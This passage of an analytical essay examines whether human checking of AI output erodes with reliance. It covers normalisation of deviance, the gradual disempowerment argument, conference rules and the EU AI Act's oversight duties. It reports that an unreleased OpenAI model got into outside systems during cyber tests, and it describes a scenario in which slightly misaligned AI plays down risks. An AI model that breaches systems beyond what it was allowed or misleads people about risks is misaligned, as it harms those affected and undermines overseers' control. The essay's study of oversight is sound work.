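In the YouGov survey for Anthropic, the best comparison of users and non-users on regulation, the heaviest users were about as likely as the public to want government involved in AI but much less likely to want companies to slow down. This fits the British result, though early adopters may have held these views before they used AI.

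People may also give up on oversight because they doubt regulators. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans, a reversal since 2024, so some of the change probably reflects who is in office. Someone who has lost faith in regulators might demand better ones or stop asking for rules at all, and answers to the confidence question don't show which.

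### When nothing goes wrong

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the *normalisation of deviance* in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers repeatedly judged the risk acceptable. In Vaughan's account, they mostly followed the procedures, but their standard for acceptable risk had loosened.

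Skipped checks on AI could work the same way. Suppose each member of a ten-person team skips five checks a week, and one skipped check in 2,000 lets through an error that does serious harm. After 13 weeks the team has skipped 650 checks, and there is a 72% chance that none of them has caused serious harm. Newcomers would learn that skipping checks is normal on the team.

If a team skips 650 checks without harm, that is weak evidence that skipping is safe, because the record is also compatible with a harm rate as high as about 1 in 220. If each check takes 3 minutes, the team has saved about 32 hours. If each serious error loses the team 50 hours, the expected loss is about 16 hours at a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 and about 150 hours at 1 in 220. The record therefore can't establish whether skipping the checks was sensible.

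The Challenger engineers could see damaged O-rings after a flight, but an error in an unchecked contract stays hidden until somebody relies on the faulty clause. Reviewing a random sample of the unchecked work would provide evidence of such errors.

Judging by the closest real cases, experience with AI can make a group's practice either looser or stricter. The 400 code reviewers became more lenient with AI-written changes as they gained experience, while open-source projects came to merge far fewer AI-written changes without review.

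### Gradual disempowerment

The worry about norms also extends to whole societies, where people could lose control of their economies and governments. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

One argument is that companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies need workers and states need taxpayers. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, even if its laws don't require it. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens. Votes and purchases may then count for less too, because people with little economic weight find it harder to influence institutions. This can happen without any AI seeking power, as long as each company and ministry hands over the tasks that AI does better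 or more cheaply.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition puts companies that insist on strict human oversight at a disadvantage. If so, oversight can weaken even among people who don't trust AI. Using the figures from the paralegal's example, suppose two law firms each use AI to summarise 1,000 contracts, 99% of the summaries are correct, and clients lose ten hours to each error.

| | Checks every summary | Checks one in ten |
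|---|---|---|
| Hours the firm spends checking | 50 | 5 |
| Errors that reach clients | 1 | 9 |
| Hours clients lose to errors | 10 | 90 |
| Total hours | 60 | 95 |

Clients as a group would do better to pay for a firm that checks its summaries carefully. But they see a less careful firm's lower bill at once, while its errors may take years to surface. The careful firm then has to check less or lose the work, even if everyone there believes each summary should be checked. This argument depends on clients being unable to judge quality. Audits, insurers and lawsuits would all make errors easier to see and careful firms easier to reward.

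The company that told its programmers to double their output, and then saw human review become rarer, offers some evidence of this pressure.

At academic conferences, a growing workload can weaken checking even when nobody cuts staff. According to *Explaining the New Policies* from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions to two similar conferences rose by 50% and 66% in a year, and submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR tripled to 60,000. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. Its committee has 99 members, so each would handle about 17 papers even if only one member read each paper.

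Dependence is harder to observe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate lock societies in to a technology, often more than its merits do. Railway gauges are a standard example, because changing them is very expensive once a country has laid track and built trains to one width.

Losing staff could make it harder for an organization to stop using AI. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system has a fault that costs $200,000 a year. If the fault appears in the first year, when going back to the old way of working would cost $50,000, the hospital switches the system off. If it appears five years later, the staff who knew the old way have left, and going back would cost $2 million. The hospital may well keep using the system then, though nobody there has come to think faults more acceptable.

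The colonoscopy studies only partly support this. The Polish study suggested that doctors lose skill, but the Norwegian one found no clear loss. Neither study followed a hospital that wanted to give up its system but couldn't.

### Two objections

Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment contain only feedback that makes things worse, whereas people notice what is happening to them, interpret it and organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely.

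This is a good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly, but a weaker reason to think people would stop it. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the early revolts were often short-lived. National opinion can also stay firm while workplace norms slip. For example, someone can tell AP-NORC that humans must stay in control of AI and still approve AI-written code at work without reading it.

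*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post of rough notes, challenges the economic argument for gradual disempowerment. People would still own the companies and machines, so they would receive the income even if they earned no wages, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. If AI reliably does what its owners want, the more likely danger is that a few owners and officials end up with most of the power. The post's rough guess is that all humans losing control despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its owners don't share).

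According to the post, handing decisions to AI could be a good thing if the AI is more competent and better motivated than people are. The paralegal who checked less after getting a better model made the same judgment on a small scale. So a drop in checking is a bad sign only if it outpaces the improvement in the AI, and few studies of checking measure both.

The second is that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond. That is probably right for problems people can see, such as mass unemployment. It is less convincing for errors nobody notices, because a slow decline in checking also makes people less likely to find them. The author's own best case for the disempowerment scenario is largely about norms. In it, companies gain an edge by using slightly misaligned AI, people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, and most come to prefer AI that plays down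 the risks.

### Institutions that tightened their rules

STOC responded to the surge in papers with stricter rules. Each author may submit at most five papers, the papers are public and carry their authors' names, and authors must record a talk explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a video of 20 to 30 minutes with at least one author visible, and prohibit AI-generated presenters. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

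Other conferences have similar rules. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, lets authors use generative AI but forbids reviewers to delegate their judgment to a language model, and may reject papers submitted by reviewers who do. ICLR limits submissions from groups of authors that include no reviewer.

FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned text written by language models in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). Authors remain fully responsible for the work. The standard at these conferences seems to be shifting from whether authors wrote the text themselves to whether they understand it and take responsibility for it. Whether that weakens oversight depends on whether anyone tests their understanding, as STOC is trying to do.

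Stricter rules can also be a sign that an informal norm is failing. STOC's organisers write that researchers in the field used to hold back weak papers themselves because they knew the conference's standard, and that newcomers who generate papers with AI may not. The cap replaces some of that self-restraint. Submissions still exceeded the 1,200 to 1,600 that the organisers thought likely, though there might have been far more without the cap. The organisers call the new rules experiments.

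eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its rules and, in August 2026, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities.

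In September, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on their most advanced models. Its long-term aim is safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release.

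These cases show that organisations can become stricter as they use AI more, but they may not be typical. STOC's organisers could count the submissions, and OpenAI could hardly overlook a model getting into other people's systems. A law firm whose AI misreads one clause in a thousand gets no such obvious sign of a problem. Organisations also tend to announce stricter rules and keep quiet about less thorough checking, so the public record probably makes tightening look more common than it is. OpenAI's pause of a training run also shows little about whether a company could switch off a system that its customers rely on, because no hospital or bank depended on the unfinished model.

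### Can the law hold the norm in place?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many that employers use for hiring and banks use for credit decisions. Article 14 requires that people can override and stop these systems, and it mentions the tendency to "over-rely" on their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a share of errors that overseers must catch, so an overseer who approves everything could look compliant until something goes wrong.

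The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The benefit of a second person depends on how alert both are. If each independently catches 90% of errors, the share missed falls from 10% with one person to 1% with two. If each catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that the coding-agent testers refused, the share missed falls from 86% to 75%. The benefit may be smaller than this, because each person may check less carefully in the belief that the other will check.

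The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. On that schedule, employers will have had five years to form habits with chatbots before the duty applies to them.

A duty to oversee can survive reliance on the system, but awareness alone is unlikely to be enough. Overseers need time to check, regular practice at doing the task themselves, and a way to find out what they miss. The law's main advantage is that it also applies to competitors, so a firm that checks every summary loses less business to firms that would otherwise skip the checks. That works only if regulators can tell whether overseers checked a summary or just clicked to approve it. Regulators could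 ask employers to report each year how many harmless planted errors their overseers caught. Those reports, together with a yearly question about how much checking colleagues expect of one another, would show whether the norm was weakening.
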